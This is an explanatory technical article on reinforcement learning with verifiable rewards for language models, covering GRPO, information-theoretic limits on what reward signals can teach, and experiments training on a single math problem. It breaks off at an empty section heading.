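# Evidence that reinforcement learning on language models changes little information in the weights

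## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and four meanings of "little information"

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method in which a language model works on problems and a computer program checks its answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions, that determine its output) to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming. It is a main part of training "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

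Since 2025, experiments have raised the suspicion that this training writes very little information into the weights. In some, researchers train on a single problem or assign rewards at random. In others, they train only a tiny set of added parameters, or count how many of the stored weights change. "Little information" can mean at least four quantities in this work, and an update can be small by one measure and large by another.

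### From pretraining to RLVR

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that might follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy.

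Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most recipes. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses under the same next-token objective as in pretraining, so every response token supplies a target. Because people or another model wrote the responses, SFT can show a model a solution it would never have produced itself.

RLVR gives the model problems and a checker but no example solutions. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe. RLVR was the last stage of that recipe, after SFT and tuning on preferences between pairs of responses. According to Lambert, the first two stages used about a million examples each, and the RLVR stage used about 10,000 prompts. The RLVR stage has since grown. For DeepSeek's R1, which made RLVR famous, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of the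 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert expects that share to keep rising.

Some developers skip SFT and apply RLVR directly to a pretrained model, while others start from a model that already follows instructions. The useful base for judging what reinforcement learning adds is the model it started from, although "base model" often means only the pretrained model.

### One training step with eight attempts

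The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. For example, given a word problem whose answer is 42, the model samples eight complete responses, called rollouts or episodes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used eight rollouts per prompt. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with 42. If two rollouts are right and six are wrong, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25.

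Next the algorithm works out each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than its group. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of that rollout (1 or 0), $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean gives +0.75 for the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, turns these into about +1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights so that every token in the correct rollouts becomes more probable in its context, and every token in the wrong ones less probable.

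The rule behind that change is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns with them. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The problem is $x$, and the rollout has $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, gives $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. $A$ is the rollout's advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and over rollouts sampled from the model itself. In practice, the algorithm estimates this average from the rollouts it has sampled and moves the weights a small step, $\theta \leftarrow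 \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

GRPO adds two restraints. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, write out the full objective, which the algorithm maximises. With the symbols above, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

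where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The objective is the average of these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, averaged again over the $G$ rollouts in the group. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, for a small constant $\epsilon$. Once a token in a correct rollout has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, it stops pushing on the weights; the lower limit does the same for tokens in wrong rollouts. The last term penalises drift: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many recent reasoning runs leave this term out, Lambert notes. At the first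 step on a fresh batch every ratio equals 1, and apart from the penalty the objective then has the same kind of gradient as the simpler formula, rescaled by rollout length and by the group's standard deviation.

All the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so a correct answer reached through a clumsy or even mistaken step reinforces that step too. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem on that pass. Developers therefore often select training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The model trains only on text it wrote itself, so each training step can only reweight what it already produces. Over many steps it can still drift a long way from its starting behaviour, because each step changes what it samples next.

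### Four quantities

Reward bits are the information that the rewards can supply. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that every token provides a signal in pretraining, whereas a reasoning model may have to produce tens of thousands of tokens for a single reward. Reward bits limit what training can learn from the checker. They don't measure how much other information ends up in the weights, such as traces of which rollouts the model happened to sample.

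Capacity is the most information that the trained parameters could store. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, uses a rule of thumb of two bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained in 2024 by training networks on synthetic facts. By that rule, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, lowers the capacity because it trains far fewer parameters. The two-bit figure describes networks trained for a very long time on synthetic data, so it is a rough guide for a short reinforcement-learning run.

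Description length is the number of bits needed to rebuild the update (the difference between the weights before and after training), given the base model and a fixed decoding scheme. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses it to limit how far the trained model's accuracy on new problems can be from its accuracy on the training problems. The fewer bits the update takes, the tighter this limit is. No general procedure finds the shortest possible description, so any measured length is an upper bound under one encoding. The method trains a large-capacity model first and compresses the update afterwards, so a short description does not show that training an equally small set of parameters would have been enough to find the update.

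Subtracting the old weights from the new shows the size and shape of the weight change. Size usually means a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after. It depends on the number format, because the 16-bit format bf16 rounds away small changes that the 32-bit format fp32 keeps. Rank is the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix, which LoRA limits.

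### A toy update

Imagine a model that is a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with a million weights. Suppose an update changes every weight by 0.001, and a standard random-number generator, started from a 32-bit seed, picks whether each weight goes up or down. Anyone with the generator can rebuild the update from the seed and a 16-bit number for the step size, which total 48 bits. Without the generator, the signs of the changes look like a million coin flips and take a million bits to write down.

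A second update changes 10,000 of the million weights, scattered at random, each by its own arbitrary 16-bit amount, typically around 0.01. The other 99% stay exactly the same. Listing which weights changed takes about 81,000 bits, and listing the amounts takes another 160,000. A third update is the product of a column of 1,000 numbers and a row of 1,000 numbers, so it has rank one but changes every weight. Describing it takes 2,000 16-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits.

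| Version of the update | Weights changed | Norm of the change | Bits to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs from a seed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 48 |
| Scattered, arbitrary amounts | 10,000 | about 1 | about 241,000 |
| Rank one | 1,000,000 | 1, if scaled to match | 32,000 |

The sparsest update has by far the longest description. Neither the norm nor the capacity distinguishes the three updates. All million weights are open to training in each case, so the two-bit rule gives a capacity of about two million bits. Zhu and colleagues use a method close to the seeded version, an adapter that multiplies fixed random matrices by a short trained list of numbers.

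The rewards can supply more or fewer bits than it takes to describe the update. If training used 1,000 verdicts, the rewards supplied at most 1,000 bits, which is more than it takes to describe the seeded update and far fewer than it takes to describe the scattered one. Training could still produce the scattered update, because the random draws behind the rollouts also shape the weights. Someone who could rerun the training program could then rebuild that update from the problems, the random seed and the 1,000 verdicts, provided that the computer's arithmetic repeats exactly. The 241,000 bits apply to a decoder that can only read off positions and amounts, so a claim about description length means little without knowing what the decoder can do.

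### The models and the tests

Most of the evidence concerns a few families of models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5-Math is Alibaba's line of mathematics models. Researchers mostly use the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Instruct is the general-purpose version, already tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3 is Meta's family, and researchers often use it as a check on Qwen. Thinking Machines, for example, chose Llama-3.1-8B for some of its tests because Qwen's pretraining included data meant to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo with its training data, so researchers can look up what the model was trained on.

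Three mathematics benchmarks recur. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and has only 30 questions a year, so a single question changes the score by more than three percentage points. Wang and colleagues ran each AIME set eight times and averaged the scores. The strongest models now answer nearly every GSM8K and MATH-500 question correctly, but both benchmarks can still measure changes in models with a few billion parameters.

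Scores are usually pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ sampled attempts. The two can differ greatly. For example, a model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a given problem on each independent try has a 56 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. Wu and colleagues treat the model's pass@16 before training as a plausible ceiling on what it can already do. If training raises pass@1 towards that ceiling but not beyond it, the model has become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to giving the model a new ability.

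### Does reasoning training teach little?

A small update does not by itself show that the base model already had the ability that training appears to add. Lambert has long described post-training as drawing out a base model's potential, though he now thinks this description fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models. The four quantities measure how much information the rewards delivered, how much the parameters could hold, how briefly the update can be written down, and how far the weights moved. They do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it could have solved the same problems before training. Determining whether reasoning training teaches little therefore requires comparing these measurements with tests of what the base model could already do. So far, nearly all the measurements come from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters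 trained on mathematics.

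## How much information the rewards can supply

A checker that marks a rollout right or wrong gives the training algorithm at most one bit of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, argues that reinforcement learning should therefore need very little capacity in the trained parameters.

### From a verdict to one bit

The model writes its own rollouts, so before the checker runs, a rollout contains no information about which answers will earn a reward beyond what earlier training put into the weights. New information can enter only through the reward, which affects the policy gradient only through the advantage. A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit, so by this argument training can absorb at most one bit about the task per rollout.

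Thinking Machines also state this in terms of mutual information. $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the number of bits that $X$ reveals, on average, about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$. Let $F$ be the unknown rule that decides which answers earn a reward, $h$ the history of training so far, $s$ the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, and $A$ its advantage. The update from that rollout is $g = sA$, and

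$$I(g;F\mid h)\ \le\ I\big((s,A);F\mid h\big)\ =\ I(A;F\mid s,h)\ \le\ H(A)$$

The first step holds because $g$ can be computed from $s$ and $A$, and computation cannot add information about $F$. The equality holds because the model wrote the rollout, so $s$ alone provides no new information about $F$. The last step holds because a number cannot carry more bits of information than its entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable it is. Since $h$ covers everything that came before, the limits for successive rollouts add up, so $n$ rollouts can supply at most $n$ bits.

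In GRPO, a rollout's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group, so it can take more than two values. If it can take $B$ distinguishable values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits. (*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) gives this limit with $B$ as the batch size instead of the number of distinguishable values.) But in a group of eight, the eight binary verdicts determine all eight advantages, so the group supplies at most eight bits, regardless of rollout length or model size.

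Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could extract more from each episode. Rewards that give partial credit would also raise the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the limit at 32 bits for a reward stored as a 32-bit number, but says a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them.

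### The totals for two training runs

Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 rollouts per problem. Each rollout was judged right or wrong, which supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At two bits per parameter, the 8 billion weights of the Llama model in these runs could hold about 50,000 times as much. Even a rank-1 adapter for the model, with about 3 million parameters, could hold about 6 million bits.

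Their second example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without SFT. Thinking Machines say its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report, lists the same batch size for a smaller, 32-billion-parameter variant. The full training run therefore had about 5.3 million rollouts, whose rewards could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 670 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicted from this figure that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

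In SFT, the information grows with the length of the example responses. Language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token on their training data, according to Thinking Machines. At that rate, 10,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10 million bits, roughly thirty times the ceiling for the MATH run. This is also an upper estimate, because it is the information a model would need to memorize the solutions word for word, which is more than it needs to do well on new problems. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to isolate the part that generalizes, using the losses that developers already log during fine-tuning.

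### Predictable verdicts carry less

A verdict carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy of the verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table applies this to the 320,000 verdicts of the MATH run, assuming every problem had the same success rate $p$ throughout. Its last column gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers, $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

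| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Ceiling for 320,000 verdicts | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 320,000 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 260,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 150,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 26,000 | 8% |

The figures for 75, 90 and 99 per cent are the same as those for 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so the ceiling also falls as a model masters its training problems. An average success rate can hide this. A model that solves half its problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent averages 50 per cent, but each verdict carries only 0.47 bits for anyone who knows which half the problem is in.

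Real runs supply well under one bit per rollout. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with a group of eight rollouts per task. In their baseline runs on programming tasks, an average of 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in each batch contained both successes and failures. In mathematics, the average was 61 to 66 of 128. Many of the mixed groups in programming had only one success or one failure. Eight failures show that those eight attempts were wrong, but GRPO makes no update from a group whose rollouts all had the same outcome, so that information never reaches the weights.

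### Signal and noise over many rollouts

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) offers an explanation of how so few bits can improve a model much. It gives the same upper limit on the information in the rewards, $k$ times the entropy of the reward for $k$ rollouts on a problem. The rollouts contain far more information than that because the model words each one differently, but none of it helps with the task without the rewards. Training with the rewards repeatedly pushes features that tend to accompany success in the same direction, while the pushes on unrelated features change direction from one group of rollouts to the next and tend to cancel.

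For example, suppose checking the arithmetic makes a correct answer more likely, while opening with "First" instead of "Let's" makes no difference. In one group, both correct rollouts may happen to open with "First", so the update favours that opening by accident. If such accidents are independent from group to group, their sum grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the total push towards checking grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the push towards checking is a tenth the size of the accidental push in a single group, its total after 10,000 groups will be ten times the size of the accidental total.

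Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT has no reward to separate the steps that matter in a demonstration from incidental wording. The model has to treat every token as equally informative and store the useful and the useless together. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why reinforcement learning can work with far fewer trained parameters than SFT.

A more speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reaches a similar view. It notes that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts tends to work less well than policy gradients, even though SFT gets a target at every token, and concludes that the objective explains the difference. It also infers from the shortage of bits that reinforcement learning can only reach behaviour a few bits away from the base model. The essay reports no measurements, and "a few bits away" has no fixed meaning without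 a specified decoder.

The cancellation is also only relative, because the total accidental push still grows with the square root of the number of groups. Each update changes what the model samples next, so an early accidental push can reinforce itself.

### What else reaches the weights

The one-bit ceiling applies only to the reward. An update also contains other information, and the largest addition comes from the randomness of sampling. In their work on generalization bounds, Zhu and colleagues make this randomness explicit by rewriting the sampling procedure. To choose each token, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds each number to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Once the random numbers are fixed, the rollout depends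 only on the problem and the weights.

The update therefore depends on the random draws as well as the verdict. If a rollout's tokens average 0.3 bits of uncertainty, a 1,000-token rollout contains 300 bits of sampling noise and at most one bit of verdict. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, including those that *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) calls routine, so wording that had no effect on the answer still changes the weights.

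The problems also add information to the weights, because the gradient for a rollout depends on the problem's text and the developers' choice of problems reflects what the model can and cannot do. Sometimes the prompt also defines success. For tasks such as following instructions, where there may be no reference answer, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) constructs the reward from the prompt and the response, so the model gets feedback about the task without an answer key.

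The first premise, that the model writes its own rollouts, holds less well when the model uses tools. In a programming task, a rollout may include test results or file contents, which can give the model information about the task before it receives a reward. The argument best fits single-turn mathematics, which most of the experiments on small updates use.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested part of the argument directly. They trained the same adapter with SFT and with GRPO, then measured how much it had stored about its training examples. They defined this as the number of bits the model saves in encoding an example, compared with a reference that has no knowledge of that example. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, SFT stored about three times as much as GRPO. SFT gets few target tokens from answers only a few digits long, so the ratio could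 be very different for long written solutions.

The same researchers also planted secret numbers in some of the answers. SFT stored 92 per cent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of the bits of eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never sampled a secret and so had no reward to learn it from. This supports the premise that the contents of an answer key reach the weights only when a rollout matches them. The measure covers only information about the training examples, so it does not show how much sampling noise the adapter stored.

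### A second ceiling

The ceiling that comes from counting verdicts is loose, because many verdicts repeat what earlier ones revealed. Suppose a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, with every value equally likely beforehand. The answer then holds about 10 bits. Once a rollout has matched it, that match is enough to predict the verdict on every later rollout for that problem. No number of verdicts can reveal more about the answer than those 10 bits. The answer key for 10,000 such problems holds about 100,000 bits, less than a third of the ceiling that comes from counting 320,000 verdicts (32 per problem). In the notation of the proof, the information revealed about $F$ cannot exceed the entropy of $F$.

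A similar limit applies to the description length of the whole update. A decoder that can rerun the training exactly can recompute the checker's verdicts and the weight changes, so the description doesn't have to list either. It is at most as long as the problems, the answer key, the checker and the random seed combined, however many rollouts the run used. Most of that length comes from the problems and their answers, because the checker is often a short program that compares two answers and the seed may take only 32 or 64 bits.

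Such a decoder needs as much computing power as the original training run. SFT and pretraining have the same kind of ceiling, with the training text in place of the problems and answers. In pretraining, that text is trillions of tokens long.

Both ceilings also leave out the work of solving the problems. A mathematics problem normally determines its answer, so a program that could solve all the problems would not need the answer key. The verdicts give the model new information only because it cannot yet solve the problems reliably.

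The ceilings imply that a small number of parameters could in principle store everything the rewards reveal about the task. They do not guarantee that training can find such a compact update, or imply that training all the weights will leave most of them unchanged. The ceilings are furthest apart when a run takes many rollouts from few problems. One word problem and its answer may need only a few hundred bits if a language model compresses the text, but a developer can collect many thousands of verdicts on attempts to solve it.

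## Training on a single problem

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem raised a small model's scores on six benchmarks almost as much as training on 1,209 problems did. This is the most direct test so far of how little outside information RLVR needs. The main objection is that much of the gain comes from the model learning to finish its solutions and format its answers as expected.

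### The wind problem

Wang and colleagues drew a pool of 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. To rank them, they first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the whole pool for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every epoch, meaning every pass through the pool. If $s_{i,e}$ is the accuracy on problem $i$ in epoch $e$, and there are $E$ epochs, the problem's score is the variance

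$$v_i = \operatorname{var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E})$$

A problem scores high if the model went from failing it to solving it or alternated between the two, and scores zero if the model always or never solved it.

In the top-ranked problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area $A$ times the cube of the wind speed $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. With $P = kAV^3$, the known case gives $4 = k \cdot 2 \cdot 512$, so $k = 1/256$. The unknown case then gives $V^3 = 2048$, so $V \approx 12.70$. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

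The untrained model usually gets as far as the cube root. Out of 128 sampled solutions, 57.8 per cent ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3 per cent ended in 12.8, the dataset's label. Training on that label therefore rewards a less accurate answer than the one the model already gives most often. Correcting the label to 12.7 made little difference to the best MATH-500 score, which was 73.4 per cent, against 74.8 per cent with 12.8. A label of 4, which the model could learn to give but which is far from the correct answer, cut the score to 57.0 per cent.

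The training software needs at least 128 problems to fill a batch, so the researchers used 128 copies of a single problem. Each copy had eight rollouts, for a total of 1,024 per step.

### One problem against 1,209

Training on the wind problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 72.8 per cent. Its average over six benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) rose from 17.6 to 35.0 per cent. Training on a geometry problem that ranked 13th gave the study's headline figures, which were slightly higher at 73.6 and 35.7 per cent. Training on the full pool of 1,209 problems gave 73.6 and 35.9 per cent. Training on the wind and geometry problems together gave an average of 36.6 per cent, about the same as the 36.7 per cent from all 7,500 training problems in MATH.

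The ranking mattered less than the procedure suggests. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time. Training on twelve of them raised the MATH-500 score to between 64.0 and 74.4 per cent, and the problem with the lowest variance in the pool gave 72.2 per cent. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong label and the other was too hard, but it still improved, to 54.0 and 45.0 per cent respectively. The subject of the training problem also poorly predicted where the model would improve. Training on a number theory problem produced a lower score on number theory than training on a precalculus problem did.

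The reasoning the problem requires matters more. When the researchers reduced the wind problem to its hardest step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, the model's MATH-500 score reached only 65.4 per cent. They suggest that the full problem allows more varied reasoning because the model also has to set up the equation and find the constant.

They repeated the experiment on five other models. The table gives average scores across six benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is the gain from training on the wind problem divided by the gain from training on the full pool.

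| Model | Before | Wind problem | 1,209 problems | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

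Training on one problem comes close to training on the full pool only for the two Qwen2.5-Math base models, and the ranking used to pick the problem came from one of these. For Llama, the share of the full pool's gain that one problem achieves is uncertain, because even the full pool added just 2.3 points and most runs began to deteriorate before step 200. The DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long solutions, got worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen, reaching 47.9 per cent with sixteen. On general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, sixteen problems gave 21.0 per cent, nearly as much as the full pool. The number of problems needed is small in every case, though sometimes more than one.

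### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model's accuracy on its single training problem approached 100 per cent before step 100, but its benchmark scores kept rising long after that. With the wind problem, the six-benchmark average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

This is puzzling at first, because GRPO makes no update from a group whose rollouts all succeed. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model still makes occasional mistakes. Their training objective includes an entropy bonus, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more possible next tokens. This keeps the rollouts varied, and occasionally one fails. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each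 success +0.38. A rare failure therefore pushes the model strongly away from whatever caused it. Consistent with this explanation, the measured policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100.

Without the entropy bonus, the scores improved little after step 150. Adding the bonus raised them by 2.3 points on average, and sampling the training rollouts at a higher temperature (which makes them more random) added another 0.8. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bonus encourages the model to try new ways of reasoning, while grading penalises any that lead to wrong answers to the problem it has already solved.

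The model began to overfit after about 1,400 steps on the wind problem, or 1.4 million rollouts. Its solutions to that problem began to turn into long strings of multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. The damage was largely confined to that problem. At step 1,860 the model still scored 74 per cent on MATH-500, and its answers to the test problems were still readable.

### Gains from an entropy bonus alone

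In one version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward, so training supplied no reward bits. They trained only on the entropy bonus, using the wind problem as the prompt. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had risen from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 17.6 to 25.0 per cent on the six-benchmark average. Tianle Wang reran the experiment with the original code in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* and saw MATH-500 rise from 39.8 to 63.8 per cent.

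The effect is smaller on other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.2 points on MATH-500 in 4 steps, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 7.0 points in 10 steps. If training continues, the output becomes more and more random until test scores fall to zero. Someone has to stop the run at the right moment, and choosing that moment takes a few bits of information from outside the run.

The entropy bonus contains no information about mathematics. It only flattens the model's token probabilities, which can help if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonus mostly corrects the format of the model's answers, because the results resemble those of training on a reward for format alone.

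### One problem and science questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *One Sample to Rule Them All* whether training on a single problem could also improve answers about physics, chemistry and biology. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, for 140 steps with 2,048 rollouts per step (about 290,000 rollouts). Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average score across the subjects they tested from 6.4 to 29.2 per cent. Training on the MATH dataset gave 19.5 per cent, and training on a selected subset of 1,389 MATH problems gave 25.0 per cent.

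The same group also had stronger models write problems that combine several sciences, and chose the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills. The task is to find how many photons of violet light are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Li and colleagues report that training on this problem worked better than training on any of the ordinary mathematics problems. The official answer is 2, but with the constants given in the problem, two photons fall about 0.2 per cent short of the required energy, so the correct answer is strictly 3. As with the wind problem, the label did not have to be exactly right for training to work.

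Much of the improvement may come from a low starting point. The base model scored 5.1 per cent on biology. The biology questions come from multiple-choice tests, including MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10 per cent. A score below chance suggests the model often gave no answer the scoring program could read. Putting the prealgebra problem into the prompt as a worked example, without training, raised the biology score to 40.3 per cent and the overall average to 19.4 per cent. Training on the problem raised them to 51.7 and 29.2 per cent. The example in the prompt therefore accounts for more than half of the average gain.

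### Counting the outside information

A run of 2,000 steps on the wind problem uses about two million rollouts. Each rollout's pass-or-fail reward can supply at most one bit, so the run could supply up to two million bits. That limit falls once the model has solved the problem. If the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, each reward supplies at most 0.08 bits, and the 1.9 million rollouts after step 100 could supply about 160,000 bits in total.

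The answer key sets a far lower limit on the information, because every rollout is graded against the same number. The base model gave the original label, 12.8, in one sample out of sixteen, so under the model's own probabilities that label carries four bits. The corrected label, 12.7, carries only 0.8 bits, because the model gave that answer more than half the time, and training on it worked about as well.

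Besides the label, the run's only inputs are the checker and the text of the problem. The checker is the same for every problem, and the text is about 300 characters long and compresses to a few hundred bits.

The researchers' choices add a little more information. Picking one problem out of 1,209 adds at most $\log_2 1209 \approx 10.2$ bits, including anything the ranking could pass on from the preliminary run over the whole pool. They also saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best benchmark average. Choosing among 100 saved versions adds at most 6.6 bits. This can inflate a score somewhat by favouring a lucky version, but 6.6 bits cannot encode the answers to hundreds of test problems.

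This totals a few hundred bits. At the same rate, the full pool of 1,209 problems contains a few hundred thousand bits, but the extra information raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average across six benchmarks by less than one point.

Rebuilding the update from these few hundred bits would require repeating the whole run. Using a single problem did not save computation either, and Wang and colleagues note that it may take more computation than training on many.

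### Answers that never arrive

The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did this in only 60 per cent of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40 per cent of the responses ended in repetition. One response consisted of the question followed by the word "Highlight" over and over, with no answer.

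To measure how much of the gain comes from fixing this, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a format reward, which gives 1 for any response that contains a readable final answer, right or wrong. They also put the wind problem and a solution generated by the model itself in the prompt, without any training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with scores in per cent.

| Treatment | MATH-500 | Six-benchmark average |
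|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem as an example in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Format reward, wind problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct-answer reward, cube root of 2,048 | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Correct-answer reward, wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Correct-answer reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training with the format reward alone, which uses no answer key, raises the MATH-500 score by 29.4 points, or 80 per cent of the 36.8 points gained by training on the wind problem. It raises the six-benchmark average by 11.6 points, or two thirds of the 17.4 points gained with the wind problem.

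The untrained model's "format" problem was that it failed to reach an answer at all, not that it put correct answers in the wrong place. The researchers used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. By this measure the untrained model scored 35.8 per cent, almost the same as the 36.0 per cent from the scoring program. A reward for readable answers teaches the model to stop rambling and give one, which is a real improvement but not a new ability to do mathematics.

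### Weak baselines

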